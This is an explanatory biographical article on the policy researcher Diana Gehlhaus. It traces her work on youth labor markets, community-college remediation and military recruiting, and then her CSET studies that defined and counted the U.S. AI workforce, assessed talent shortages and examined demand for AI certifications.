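# Diana Gehlhaus: from labor and education policy at RAND to research on the U.S. AI workforce

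## Who is Diana Gehlhaus, and what did she study before AI?

Diana Gehlhaus is an American economist and policy researcher who studies how people enter technical work and how employers and governments find them. She did most of her writing on artificial intelligence at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on technology and security. There she led a series of reports that defined the U.S. AI workforce, counted it and proposed policy for it. Her work with Santiago Mutis put the count at about 14 million people. She later advised the Defense Department's AI office on talent.

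Diana Gehlhaus came to AI research late, after working as an economist. Her CSET staff biography, *Diana Gehlhaus*, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics from Bucknell University, a master's in applied economics from Johns Hopkins, and early jobs at the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the U.S. Export-Import Bank. By September 2012 she was an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Around 2015 she became a doctoral fellow at RAND, a nonprofit research organization with its own graduate school for policy analysts (then the Pardee RAND Graduate School, now the RAND School of Public Policy). She completed her doctorate in 2020 and moved to CSET between late June 2020 and January 2021. She published her earlier work as Diana G. Carew or Diana Gehlhaus Carew.

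Both of the government jobs involved counting workers. According to an earlier biography, *Diana Gehlhaus Carew*, she worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the government's official projections of employment by occupation and contributed to the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the bureau's public guide to careers. Such projections depend on a rule for grouping jobs, which the federal Standard Occupational Classification provides. Its codes assign every U.S. job to an occupation, so that different agencies count the same workers in the same way. Her later count of the AI workforce uses those codes. At the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, she developed a method for estimating how many jobs the bank's lending supports.

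### The "Great Squeeze"

At the Progressive Policy Institute, she directed the Young American Prosperity Project, which covered the economic troubles of people who entered the job market around the 2008 recession. She started with the earnings of young graduates. *Younger workers earn $10K less than in 2005* (Tseng, 2012), an article in *Fortune*, reported the institute's finding from census data that full-time workers aged 25 to 34 with a bachelor's degree earned $64,500 in 2005 and $54,500 in 2011, after adjusting for inflation.

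She argued that middle-wage jobs were disappearing and that too few graduates had the skills for the high-wage jobs that remained. As a result, she wrote, graduates took work that needed no degree, pushing people with less schooling further down the job market or out of the labor force. In *New Fed Data Highlights the "Great Squeeze"*, Carew (2013) paired this explanation with a New York Fed finding that almost half of recent graduates were underemployed in 2012. She did not conclude that college was a waste, since graduates still found work more easily and earned more, and those from technical fields were doing markedly better than other graduates.

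Carew (2014) made the argument most fully in *Jobs and Wages for Young Americans*, a policy brief from January 2014. She calculated that 3.3 million more Americans aged 16 to 34 were outside the labor force in 2013 than in 2007, and that rising college enrollment could explain only about 60 percent of the increase. The most direct evidence for a squeeze is her table of job changes from 2009 to 2013. Young people's employment in office and administrative work fell by 10 percent among those with only a high school diploma and rose by 15 percent among those with a bachelor's degree. In transportation, it was unchanged for the first group and rose by 31 percent for the second.

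Those numbers fit displacement, but they also fit a general rise in the number of young people with degrees, which would put more college graduates in most kinds of work whether or not they displaced anyone. Total employment of young degree-holders grew by 9 percent over the period, while employment of high school graduates shrank by 2 percent. Counts by occupation and schooling cannot separate the two explanations. Food preparation, a standard example of a job that doesn't need a degree, does not show the pattern, since employment there grew by 13 percent among high school graduates and 10 percent among college graduates. Carew was suitably careful, writing that displacement "may very well be the case".

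By 2015 her emphasis had moved from the shortage of good jobs toward the training that leads to them. In *Jobs and Millennials*, Carew (2015) pointed out that computer and mathematical occupations had only 0.17 unemployed workers for each advertised job, or roughly six advertised jobs per unemployed worker, while many other graduates were struggling in the job market. She thought young people needed some credential after high school, but she doubted that a college degree for everyone was the solution and called for more pathways into work outside conventional higher education. She raised the same concern in her AI work, in an interview that CSET excerpted after she had joined the center, where she wanted opportunities in AI to reach more than "the people who fit in the four-year-college mold".

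At the Progressive Policy Institute, she also wrote about topics other than youth employment. Her author page there, *Diana G. Carew*, lists a 2015 paper with the economist Michael Mandel on regulation and growth, and two pieces on zero-rating, in which mobile carriers let customers use certain services without paying for the data.

### Remedial courses in Texas

At RAND, Gehlhaus studied remedial education at community colleges, one of the points where students most often stop progressing toward a credential. American community colleges test new students and usually send those who fall short in reading, writing or mathematics to remedial classes, which colleges call developmental education. In one study, only 20 percent of students assigned to remedial mathematics, and 37 percent of those assigned to remedial reading, completed a first college-level course within three years.

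Corequisite courses are meant to fix this by placing students directly in the college-level course while they take remedial support in the same subject that semester. Texas adopted the idea quickly, with a 2017 law that required colleges to have 75 percent of their remedial students in corequisites by fall 2020. At that point, only one design had rigorous evidence behind it, the Accelerated Learning Program from the Community College of Baltimore County. Its students were 36 percentage points more likely than students in traditional remedial sequences to complete a college-level course within a year.

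*Designing and Implementing Corequisite Models of Developmental Education*, by Daugherty, Gomez and colleagues, with Gehlhaus as third author, examined the corequisite English courses that 36 Texas colleges were actually running in fall 2016. At the five colleges that belonged to a randomized trial, the team held faculty focus groups and interviewed administrators. For the rest, it approached 55 colleges for one-hour telephone interviews, and 31 agreed. The colleges described 45 approaches, most of which fell into five types.

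| Model | Share of models | What the remedial support was |
|---|---|---|
| Paired course | 27% | Much the same remedial course as before, taken alongside the college course instead of before it |
| Extended instructional time | 23% | Extra class time on the college course's own material, mostly with the same teacher |
| Accelerated Learning Program | 18% | A small support class with the same teacher; remedial and college-ready students share the college course |
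| Academic support services | 14% | Compulsory visits to a writing center or to the teacher's office hours |
| Technology-mediated | 11% | Computer exercises that adapt to the student, done in a lab |

Colleges had the most trouble with scheduling and advising, especially for the more ambitious designs. The Baltimore model required a college to enroll two kinds of student in fixed proportions and keep the remedial group with one teacher across two courses, which registration software often could not handle. One-credit supports, common in the extended-time model, disrupted teachers' workloads and sometimes the course loads that students needed for financial aid. Attendance slipped when support meant dropping in at a writing center. Many colleges were short of the computer rooms that lab-based models needed. Paired courses required the fewest changes, but they typically left remedial students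 in separate sections from their college-ready classmates. A single teacher and mixed-ability classes, the features Daugherty and colleagues thought might matter most for effectiveness, were among the hardest to arrange.

About half the colleges also had difficulty winning over their staff. Some remedial teachers saw the reform as a step toward eliminating their jobs, and advisers who had not been briefed kept steering students into the courses they already knew. Nearly half the colleges complained that state policy was vague and about its pace. Some had not realized that the state required the support to cover reading as well as writing.

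Interviews with teachers and administrators can show what was hard to run, but the trial was needed to show whether students benefited. Gehlhaus co-authored one later paper from the trial, *Student Experiences in English Corequisite Remediation Versus a Standalone Developmental Education Course* (Daugherty, Mendoza-Graf and colleagues, 2021), but not the economic evaluation, *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Corequisite English Developmental Education* (Cunha, Miller and colleagues, 2023). The evaluation found that corequisites were the better deal for students, who paid less tuition and were more likely to succeed, but that the effect on college completion was small.

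### How teenagers decide whether to enlist

Her dissertation, *Youth Information Networks and Propensity to Serve in the Military* (Gehlhaus, 2021), examined an earlier stage, when high school students decide what to do next. She wrote it to help the military, which has chronic trouble recruiting. The Defense Department estimates that only about 30 percent of young Americans fully qualify to enlist, and many of those who do never consider it. Gehlhaus asked whom teenagers talk to about jobs and college, what information they look for, and how recruiters might use the answers.

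The work consists of three papers. The first reviews theories of how young people make decisions, from economics, psychology, sociology and the study of social networks. The second analyzes a federal survey and 68 interviews from 2019. The survey covered more than 25,000 ninth graders at 944 schools, as well as their parents. It began in the 2009–2010 school year, with follow-ups when the students were juniors and three years after graduation. The interviews were with 44 new Air Force recruits and 24 high school juniors. The third paper maps the networks of contacts and information sources and draws lessons for recruiters.

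She compared seven groups:

- those who enlisted straight out of high school
- those who enlisted at least a year later
- those who expressed interest in serving as juniors ("propensed", in the recruiters' term)
- those who neither went to college nor joined the active-duty military
- those who went to a two-year college
- those who went to a four-year college
- young women

The groups overlap, since a young woman at a four-year college belongs to two of them. For each group, Gehlhaus described the network by its size, the variety of people in it, how close the ties were, and whether those people gave the student support, passed on information or influenced a decision.

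Most students in every group were already discussing jobs or college with a parent as freshmen. They were most likely to talk with their mothers (70 to 85 percent, depending on the group), while teachers and guidance counselors mattered least at that age. Counselors mattered more by junior year, especially to college-bound students. When juniors were asked who had most influenced their college plans, 42 percent named their parents. When asked about careers, they were more likely to name themselves.

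Young women and students bound for four-year colleges had the strongest and most active networks. Those who went on to neither college nor the military had the weakest, and two-year college students came in between. Students who said they were interested in serving, and those who enlisted right after school, had limited networks, more like those of the no-college group.

The ranking may partly reflect plans students had already made. Several of the activities that counted toward an active network, such as touring a campus or searching online for college information, are things people do when they want to go to college. A seventeen-year-old who has settled on the Army has little reason to do them, and Gehlhaus acknowledged that some early enlistees may have looked poorly connected for this reason. She also stressed that this kind of network analysis shows association, not causation. A thin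 network may lead a student away from college, or a student with no interest in college may never build one. Her interviews also showed how much individuals within a group differ, which the survey averages hide. Family circumstances, emotional wellbeing and motivation all shaped whether a teenager sought advice. Some interviewees, including some headed for four-year colleges, had ignored the free information online and wanted to talk to a person instead.

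The Pentagon's recruiting-research program, Joint Advertising and Marketing Research Studies, uses the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that attitudes, social norms and confidence in one's own ability produce an intention, and that the intention produces an act. Gehlhaus began her advice to recruiters by objecting that this theory does not explain the gap between intention and action. That gap is large in recruiting, where most people who serve were not interested in joining when they were in high school, and many who were interested never join. She preferred a broader framework, the I-Change Model, which includes the older theory as one component, adds psychological and informational influences, and divides intention into phases that may or may not end in action.

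She based her practical suggestions on the timing of students' decisions and the shape of their networks. Recruiters should start as early as freshman year and keep returning, since a single message may reach students before they are listening or after they have decided. They should also vary the length, depth and platform of their material. Several female recruits told her that watching women like themselves describe military life on YouTube had convinced them they could manage it. Her most original proposal was to sort young people by their networks as well as by ZIP code or attitude. Broad advertising might be enough for a teenager with many contacts, while a message aimed at a single trusted adult could work better for one with few. She tested none of these suggestions and called for further study, so they are best read as hypotheses. She returned to military hiring at CSET, where she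 studied technical specialists rather than eighteen-year-old enlistees.

### Leaving RAND

Her last RAND publication before the move, *A Path to Recovery from COVID-19 for Small Businesses* (2020), drew on conversations with 21 owners of restaurants, shops and other small local businesses. She and fellow economists C. Richard Neu and Howard Shatz spoke with them in the first months of the pandemic. The economists reported that the owners worried most about fixed costs such as rent, utilities and insurance, which continue when a business closes. Money from the main federal aid program, the Paycheck Protection Program, had to go mostly to salaries, so it left much of these costs uncovered. Owners also asked for working capital to reopen, clearer rules, and reopening dates coordinated with neighboring jurisdictions, because they feared losing staff and customers to the next town. Twenty-one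 conversations are too few to measure how common these complaints were, and the economists did not estimate what the remedies would cost. They presented the paper as a quick assessment of a crisis in which governments would have to act on incomplete information.

Gehlhaus probably joined CSET in the second half of 2020. The commentary, published on June 25, 2020, described her as a recent graduate and an assistant policy researcher at RAND. She had submitted her dissertation that May, and RAND published it as *Youth Information Networks and Propensity to Serve in the Military* on September 30, 2021. These documents do not fit a 2019 start at CSET. The earliest report that CSET lists under her name, *The U.S. AI Workforce*, dates from January 2021, and a report of that kind takes months to prepare.

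## How did she and Santiago Mutis count the AI workforce, and does the count hold up?

When Gehlhaus joined CSET, members of Congress and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory panel, were proposing ways to enlarge the AI workforce, which had no agreed definition. The Defense Department also wanted to know how the supply of AI workers compared with what it and its contractors would need. Researchers had reasonable data on AI workers with doctorates, many of them foreign citizens, but very little on other AI workers. *The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis, 2021) tried to provide a definition and a first count. It was the first of three planned briefs, and the other two were to cover labor-market trends and policy recommendations. Mutis was a research analyst who studied the economic implications of AI and had previously worked as a management consultant,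 according to his CSET staff biography (*Santiago Mutis*).

Many earlier estimates of the supply of AI workers drew on LinkedIn profiles. Gehlhaus and Mutis defined the workforce by federal occupation codes, which Gehlhaus knew from her time at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The codes let them look up the pay, schooling, sex and race of people in those occupations, and let other researchers repeat the count each year.

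### From keywords to 54 occupations

Gehlhaus and Mutis began with a model of how an organization makes an AI product. Someone identifies a need, such as a new business product or a military capability. A team then designs, builds and tests the product, puts it into service and maintains it, often returning to earlier stages along the way. Because this work also requires people to manage the project, check that it complies with the law, and market or buy the result, they counted those workers as well as programmers. They left out people who only use or operate AI.

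Their AI workforce is the set of occupations whose members are qualified to work on an AI development team, or could do so with minor training. They sorted it into four groups:

- Technical Team 1: people who work on AI now or could move straight into it, such as software developers and statisticians
- Technical Team 2: people who could do technical AI work with at most a little more training, such as mechanical engineers, physicists and economists
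- Product Team: people who support the technical staff in developing a product, such as project managers and graphic designers
- Commercial Team: people who help an organization market, expand or acquire AI, such as marketing managers and purchasing agents

To find the occupations, they took a list of AI-related terms from Burning Glass, a company that collected online job advertisements, and added terms from writing on how firms staff AI teams. They marked 22 of the 41 keywords as "major", including "machine learning", "robotic" and "software". The 19 "minor" keywords, such as "data", "test" and "product", had many uses outside AI. They then searched for all 41 in O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes more than 950 occupations, with about 20 typical tasks for each.

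Gehlhaus and Mutis reviewed the candidate occupations from the search by hand, looking for reasons to exclude those that matched major keywords and include those that matched only minor ones. They asked whether each occupation fitted a role in their model and, if not, whether its members could fill one with minor training. For doubtful cases, they consulted a Census Bureau list of more than 33,000 job titles, which shows which kinds of worker each occupation code covers.

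Gehlhaus and Mutis put operations research analysts in Technical Team 1, for example, because these analysts "formulate mathematical or simulation models", which is close to what AI developers do. They put graphic designers in the Product Team because the occupation's listed tasks involve software, products and user experience. They thought the occupation probably included many of the user-experience designers that AI teams employ.

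This left 54 occupations. They averaged 95.2 keyword matches each, compared with 19.5 for all the others. Gehlhaus and Mutis offered this difference as a measure of the list's quality, but it is weak support because they had used the same keywords to choose the occupations.

### Fourteen million people

Gehlhaus and Mutis then matched the 54 occupations to Census Bureau codes and added up the workers in the 2018 American Community Survey, a large annual household survey.

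| Group | Workers in 2018 | Share of U.S. employment | No bachelor's degree | Women | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Team 1 | 4,759,090 | 3.0% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 20.8% | $95,010 |
| Technical Team 2 | 3,006,580 | 1.9% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 16.3% | $87,380 |
| Product Team | 4,350,740 | 2.8% | 43.8% | 47.5% | 9.8% | 10.9% | 8.6% | $69,220 |
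| Commercial Team | 1,908,340 | 1.2% | 34.4% | 53.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 8.0% | $78,360 |
| All four | 14,024,750 | 8.9% | | | | | | |
| All U.S. workers | | 100% | 64.8% | 47.4% | 11.8% | 17.4% | 6.3% | $50,340 |

The technical teams account for 7,765,670 people, or 55 percent of the total. Without the other occupations, such as marketing managers, the count would therefore be under 8 million.

Women held about a quarter of the technical jobs and about half of the others. Black and Hispanic workers were underrepresented in all four groups, especially the technical ones, while the Asian share of Technical Team 1 was more than three times the national figure. Pay was above the national average in every group. Members of Technical Team 2 had more schooling than those of Technical Team 1 but earned less, so education can't explain all of the difference in pay. Gehlhaus and Mutis suggested that employers'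 demand for Team 1's skills partly explained it.

Most people in each group had at least a bachelor's degree, but Gehlhaus and Mutis were reluctant to conclude that the jobs required one. They pointed out that young people were filling many of the fast-growing technical jobs, and that young people are more likely than earlier generations to have attended college, whatever work they do. They also cited research that about 40 percent of recent graduates were in jobs that didn't need a degree, a concern Gehlhaus also raised in her writing on the "Great Squeeze". They concluded that AI workforce policy should include training below the level of a four-year degree.

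How well the figures support that conclusion depends on which workers are counted. The Product Team has the largest share of workers without a bachelor's degree, but it includes equipment repairers and data entry keyers, who have little connection to AI. Technical Team 1 is better evidence. More than a quarter of its members had no bachelor's degree, and they earned $69,900 on average, slightly more than the average American worker whose highest degree was a bachelor's ($66,930). But the team also includes network administrators and other computer workers who may never work with an AI system, so its averages may not describe the people who build one.

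### The trouble with whole occupations

Gehlhaus and Mutis counted every person in each of the 54 occupations, with some odd results. Their total includes 185,810 aircraft mechanics, 312,220 data entry keyers and 730,700 medical and health services managers. Each of these groups is larger than the category that included the country's mathematicians, statisticians and data scientists, which had 163,670 people.

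They included aircraft mechanics because they thought mechanics could, with some training, build or repair machines that contain AI. They included health managers because those managers already run computerized record systems and could oversee the development of medical AI. They didn't explain the data entry keyers individually, but their framework assigns data preparation to the Product Team, and keyers are probably the nearest match in the federal codes.

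They also said that many people in these occupations weren't working on AI, and that nobody could estimate exactly what share were. They wanted to measure the whole pool of potential talent. This is reasonable, because a government planning to expand a workforce needs to know whom it could recruit or retrain, as well as who already develops AI.

But the argument depends on workers needing only "minor training", which they didn't measure. They judged from task descriptions that people could move into AI work, without following workers to see whether mechanics or health managers do move, how long the training takes, or whether employers would hire them afterward. The case for the mechanics is especially weak. A mechanic who learns to repair a drone that carries AI software is still doing a mechanic's job, and seems closer to the users and operators the brief excluded than to a member of a development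 team.

The exclusions weren't entirely consistent either. Gehlhaus and Mutis left out university teachers, a miscellaneous group of managers, and sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing because the relevant workers made up less than 25 percent of each Census category. They set no such threshold for the occupations they kept, so their total omits computer science professors but includes every purchasing manager in the country.

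They acknowledged that their keyword list may have been incomplete, that the final choices rested on the team's judgment, and that the Census and Labor Department codes don't match perfectly. The Census Bureau can also place two people with the same job title in different occupations. They also warned that federal codes put many relevant workers into leftover categories such as "Engineers, all other". The four largest leftover categories on their list held about 2 million workers, or 14 percent of the total.

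The White House Council of Economic Advisers later tried to measure potential talent by degree rather than occupation, because people change jobs. Someone trained in machine learning who works in finance could return to AI, but a count by occupation may miss that person. The council's *AI Talent Report* (2025) classified 154 of 2,320 academic fields as relevant to AI and counted the degrees that American institutions awarded in them. The council acknowledged that this method misses skilled people without degrees, the workers Gehlhaus and Mutis most wanted policymakers to notice. It also measures new graduates each year, so it can't replace a count of people already at work.

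### How other researchers used it

Colleagues at CSET adopted the four teams within months. In *AI and Industry*, Phinisee, Toney and Flagg (2021) used them to sort job postings from 2010 to 2019 in five industries and compared the results with news coverage. The information sector, which includes the big technology companies, dominated the news about AI, but it had far fewer AI-related postings than professional and technical services (9.1 million) or manufacturing (5.8 million). Sorting the postings by team also showed differences in the kind of worker each industry wanted. Manufacturers, for instance, advertised more Technical Team 2 jobs than Product Team jobs, unlike the other four industries.

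Phinisee and her co-authors also found that AI-related postings never grew faster than postings overall in any of the five industries. But the category includes project managers, purchasing agents and computer support staff, so it is likely to rise and fall with hiring as a whole, even if demand for AI developers is growing much faster.

CSET also applied a modified version of the definition to 6.8 million job postings in China. Dewey Murdick reported in *The U.S. AI Workforce*, a two-page summary of the center's findings and recommendations, that more than 30 percent of the postings were AI-related and that 14 percent were for technical AI-related jobs. Only about a tenth of those technical postings used terms such as "machine learning" or "robotics", which marked them as certainly belonging to the AI workforce. That share may be too low, because a posting for an AI job can leave out such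 terms. Even so, it suggests that, at least in China, most people in the technical occupations were at best potential AI workers.

### CSET's replacement

In April 2026, Luke Koslosky introduced a narrower definition in *Defining the AI Workforce*, an article for CSET. He argued that common ways of counting AI workers mix up people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose work AI may change. Counting everyone in selected occupations, as CSET had done, includes people who don't build AI and misses people who build it in other occupations. The main alternative is to count any job posting that mentions an AI skill. This picks up new kinds of work quickly, but it also counts ordinary jobs whose postings mention AI only in passing.

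CSET now counts "AI development jobs", which require specialized skills and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. In Koslosky's example, the count includes a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator. The 2021 definition would have included both.

Federal occupation codes can't make that distinction, so CSET turned to the text of job advertisements. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) described a classifier, a program that labels each posting as an AI development job or not. They started with 56,000 U.S. postings from Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass), drawing some at random and others from postings that mentioned AI or machine learning. Experts read 1,023 of these and judged 230 to be AI development jobs.

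Labeling the rest by hand would have taken too long, so Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita wrote more than 60 rough rules. One rule accepted any posting with the phrase "build machine learning pipelines", and another rejected postings for attorneys. Some rules used a language model's answer to a question about the posting. Software then used the patterns of agreement and disagreement among the rules to give each of 50,000 postings a provisional label. The two researchers trained the classifier on those labels and ran it on every U.S. posting in Lightcast's collection from January 2010 to February 2026.

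The experts applied the definition somewhat more loosely than it was worded. They accepted any job that clearly contributed to the technical development of AI, even if it required no technical AI skills. A nontechnical project manager could therefore count, which doesn't quite fit a definition that requires specialized skills.

The classifier was right on about 92 percent of 108 test postings. The published error rates imply that it found 43 of 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted 7 of the 63 other postings. (A table in the brief reverses the 45 and the 63, but the rates fit only this arrangement.) The test is small, and AI jobs made up 42 percent of it, compared with about 0.3 percent of all the postings the classifier later accepted or rejected. Because AI jobs are so rare, even a small error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the 484.6 million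 postings, it would contribute nearly 500,000 false matches to the total of 1.6 million. Most postings, such as those for nurses or truck drivers, are surely easier to reject than those in the test, so the real error rate may be much lower, though this test doesn't measure how much.

To estimate the number of workers from job postings, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by the share of its postings that were for AI development. An occupation with 100,000 workers and an AI share of 52 percent would add 52,000 to the total. The total was about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, or 0.3 percent of the U.S. workforce.

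The multiplication assumes that existing workers do AI work in the same proportion as employers advertise it. Researchers have used this kind of assumption before, but Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledged that nobody had tested it directly for AI jobs. Advertisements show whom employers want to hire next, so in a fast-growing field they may overstate how many current staff do the work. They may also understate the number if firms fill AI jobs through personal contacts without advertising them.

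### 14 million, 28 million or 519,000

The 2021 definition included all data scientists. The new one includes only about half, because 52 percent of data scientist postings since 2010 are for AI development. The share is 94 percent for machine learning engineer postings, and some of the rest are for ordinary software work.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita also applied the 2021 definition to their own data. They counted 80 million postings under it, compared with 1.6 million under the new definition, and nearly 28 million workers, about 54 times their new estimate.

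| Definition | Data | Date | AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Census survey | 2018 | 14.0 million (8.9% of workers) |
| 2021 | Census survey | 2022 | 10.4% of workers |
| 2021 | Lightcast worker profiles | 2026 | Nearly 28 million |
| 2026 | Lightcast postings and worker profiles | March 2026 | About 519,000 (0.3% of workers) |

The first and third rows come from different sources, so they don't show that the workforce doubled in eight years. The Census Bureau surveys a sample of households, while Lightcast assembles its profiles mainly from what people post online. The 2022 figure is a much better guide to growth because it uses the same survey and occupations as the 2018 count. It comes from a CSET data snapshot that has the same main title as the original brief, *The U.S. AI Workforce*. Over those four years, the Commercial Team grew fastest, by 27 percent, and the Product Team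 slowest, by 15 percent, which puts the 2022 total at roughly 16 to 18 million. Some of the gap between that total and 28 million may be later growth, but the change of data makes it impossible to say how much.

Comparing 28 million with 519,000 is fairer, since both figures rely on Lightcast's profiles. The drop comes from the change in definition and doesn't mean that Gehlhaus and Mutis miscounted. Their 14 million is a sound estimate of how many people worked in 54 occupations in 2018. It is an untested guess at how many were a short course away from AI work, and it was never an estimate of how many people built AI. Calling the whole pool "the AI workforce" invited readers to think it was, despite the explanation in the text.

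The 2026 figure is clearly the better estimate of how many people in the United States can design and train AI systems today, even with a large margin for error. The older definition is more useful for studying the wider group from which employers might recruit, especially its pay, schooling and racial makeup over time, because it connects directly to federal surveys. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita gave up some of that connection when they chose Lightcast's more detailed list of occupations over the federal codes.

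CSET kept using the 2021 definition until shortly before it published the new count. In October 2025 its Emerging Technology Observatory, which builds public data tools, launched a map of AI and cybersecurity workers called PATHWISE. According to the launch announcement, *Track emerging technology talent*, the map applied CSET's definition of the AI workforce to Lightcast's data. The observatory switched to the classifier in June 2026, as it reported in *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool*. A region's total would be far smaller after the switch, even if nobody there had changed jobs.

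## Did she think America was short of AI workers, and what did she recommend?

Gehlhaus wrote the second brief in the series with Ilya Rahkovsky, a CSET data scientist who had earlier been an economist at the Department of Agriculture (*Ilya Rahkovsky*). When CSET published it in April 2021, they thought employers probably wanted more computer and information research scientists than they could find. The evidence of a shortage was much weaker for the other occupations they examined, and they did not claim a general shortage of AI workers, which many people in Washington took for granted at the time.

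### How to look for a shortage

Nobody counts the workers whom employers failed to find, so Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky had to infer a supply-demand gap, in which employers want more of a certain kind of worker than are available. According to Murdick's summary, they used the Census Bureau's household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections, and data from Burning Glass and LinkedIn.

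Employment can grow because employers want more workers or because more people qualify, so growth alone doesn't show a shortage. If wages are also rising quickly, employers are probably competing for workers who are hard to find. The shortage can last for years if the job requires long training, because people attracted by higher pay can't qualify quickly.

Each of these signs has other explanations. Average pay in an occupation also rises when its workers become more experienced or when jobs move to expensive cities. Rapid employment growth shows that employers did find people. The bureau's projections don't estimate how many jobs will stay empty, and an employer may fill an advertised job within a week. The signs can suggest which occupations are most likely to have a gap, but not how many workers are missing.

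The evidence of a shortage across the whole AI workforce was mixed. Employment in the 54 occupations grew by 21 percent from 2015 to 2019, compared with 6 percent for all U.S. workers, and the government projected that it would grow twice as fast as total employment over the following decade. But Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky found that demand for AI workers had grown only as fast as demand for workers in general. They probably measured demand by job advertisements. If so, employers were filling AI-related jobs fast enough to expand without advertising at an unusual rate, which would be odd in a general shortage.

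They then looked closely at five occupations. Computer and information research scientists had "extremely strong" growth in both employment and wages, and the work usually requires years of advanced study. Demand was also high for software developers and for the group that includes mathematicians, statisticians and data scientists, but the education system seemed to be responding to that demand. Gehlhaus wrote in an opinion piece for The Hill, *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, that computer science and engineering were the fastest-growing undergraduate majors from 2015 to 2018 and added more than 200,000 graduates. She and Rahkovsky found no notable gap for project managers or user-experience designers.

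In the same article she distinguished a shortage of skills from a local shortage. A country may have enough software developers while a particular employer can't hire any, because it pays badly, offers little chance of promotion or is somewhere developers don't want to live. More graduates would do little to help that employer.

By October, Gehlhaus was slightly less confident about developers and data scientists, and she and her co-authors called the evidence of a gap in those occupations "mixed". They had interviewed 10 companies working on AI, which had no trouble recruiting ordinary software developers and data scientists but struggled to find "exceptional" developers and, above all, top people with doctorates. The researchers acknowledged that 10 companies can't represent the whole market, but the interviews fit the April findings.

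### The case for a wider shortage

CSET had taken a stronger position two years earlier. In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) wrote that there was a "significant talent shortage in AI, both domestically and globally". They cited data from two job sites. On Monster, listings for many AI skills rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2017. On Indeed, AI postings more than doubled from 2015 to 2018, while searches for such jobs grew slowly. They also cited high salaries and surveys in which employers complained of skill gaps.

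The disagreement comes partly from which workers were counted. Zwetsloot and colleagues sometimes used data on graduate students in computer science and computer engineering, because surveys indicated that people with graduate degrees in those fields filled most of the important roles in AI teams. Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky included project managers and designers. Both groups saw a problem among top workers. The 2019 report has better evidence about why that problem persisted. Applications to Berkeley's doctoral program in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, but the entering class grew only from 10 to 38. Fast growth in AI job listings is weaker evidence, because listings for a new skill start from a very low base and many programmers can learn the skill on the job.

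In Tech Brew's article on the April brief, *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn't Mean There's a Skills Gap*, the economist David Autor made a similar point. He said that employers scramble for talent in every hot new field, but that most AI tools don't take years to learn, unlike surgery or nuclear engineering. Research scientists' training is closer to that of surgeons, which is why Gehlhaus treated them separately.

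In January 2025, the White House Council of Economic Advisers again made the case for a wider gap. It found that postings for AI software jobs grew by an average of 31.7 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. Relevant bachelor's degrees grew by 8.2 percent a year, master's degrees by 8.5 percent and doctorates by 2.9 percent.

The 31.7 percent probably overstates the long-run pace. The council also reported that listings requiring AI skills rose by 257 percent from 2015 to 2023, or about 17 percent a year. That is still about twice the growth rate of bachelor's degrees, but the council warned that the two aren't directly comparable. Degrees measure new entrants, so even a constant number of graduates can enlarge the workforce every year. The council also couldn't separate the postings by required degree level. Its figures make a general gap more plausible than Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky's did, but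 don't establish one. The slow growth in doctorates supports their conclusion about research scientists.

More recent evidence is about whether AI is reducing demand for technical workers. Goldman Sachs economists Peng and Walker found that AI had reduced job openings in occupations that had been short of workers (Fortune, 2026). The effect was sharpest for computer and information workers, sales representatives and office supervisors, whose jobs many graduates used to enter straight from college. The Dallas Fed found that employment was falling in AI-exposed sectors, while wage growth after 2022 was unrelated to an occupation's exposure. Falling employment with ordinary wage growth is nearly the opposite of the pattern that Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky took as a sign of a gap.

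AI may not be the main cause. Hiring in general has slowed since late 2022, according to *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The Federal Reserve (2026) found no significant overall effect of AI adoption on job postings, although hiring in some occupations may have offset losses in others.

This evidence can't settle whether developers were scarce in 2019, but it makes a policy of just producing more of them look risky. Gehlhaus was right not to treat "AI workers" as a single scarce group. The 2026 studies cover broad categories of worker, so they don't show that the gap she saw among research scientists has closed.

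### Certificates that employers didn't ask for

If the shortage was mostly at the doctoral level, short courses could do little to fix it. But Gehlhaus was also interested in them because they might open AI jobs to people without a college degree. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were promoting their own certificates for this purpose. Gehlhaus and Pancorbo (2021), in *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications*, checked whether employers were asking for such certificates.

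They searched 56.1 million Burning Glass postings from 2010 to 2020 in the 54 occupations for certifications with names containing words such as "cloud", "data", "engineer" or "machine learning". Only 2.5 percent of the postings listed one, and the share hardly changed over the decade. It was 5.5 percent for Technical Team 2, 2.8 percent for Technical Team 1, and less than 1 percent for the Product and Commercial Teams. The share was 1.5 percent at Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix, Google and Microsoft.

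Even these shares are too high, because Gehlhaus and Pancorbo chose broad search terms to avoid missing anything. Most of the matches were long-established Microsoft qualifications for computer support staff, or engineering licenses that states require. The most common match in Technical Team 2 was accreditation by ABET, which approves college degree programs, so employers who asked for it were asking for a degree. None of the leading certifications was explicitly in AI or machine learning.

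The study could not show whether a certificate helps an applicant when the advertisement doesn't mention it, or helps an employee move to another job in the same company. It also covered every occupation in the 2021 definition, including many in which an AI certificate would be irrelevant. The low figure for the technology companies therefore matters most, since they were promoting the idea.

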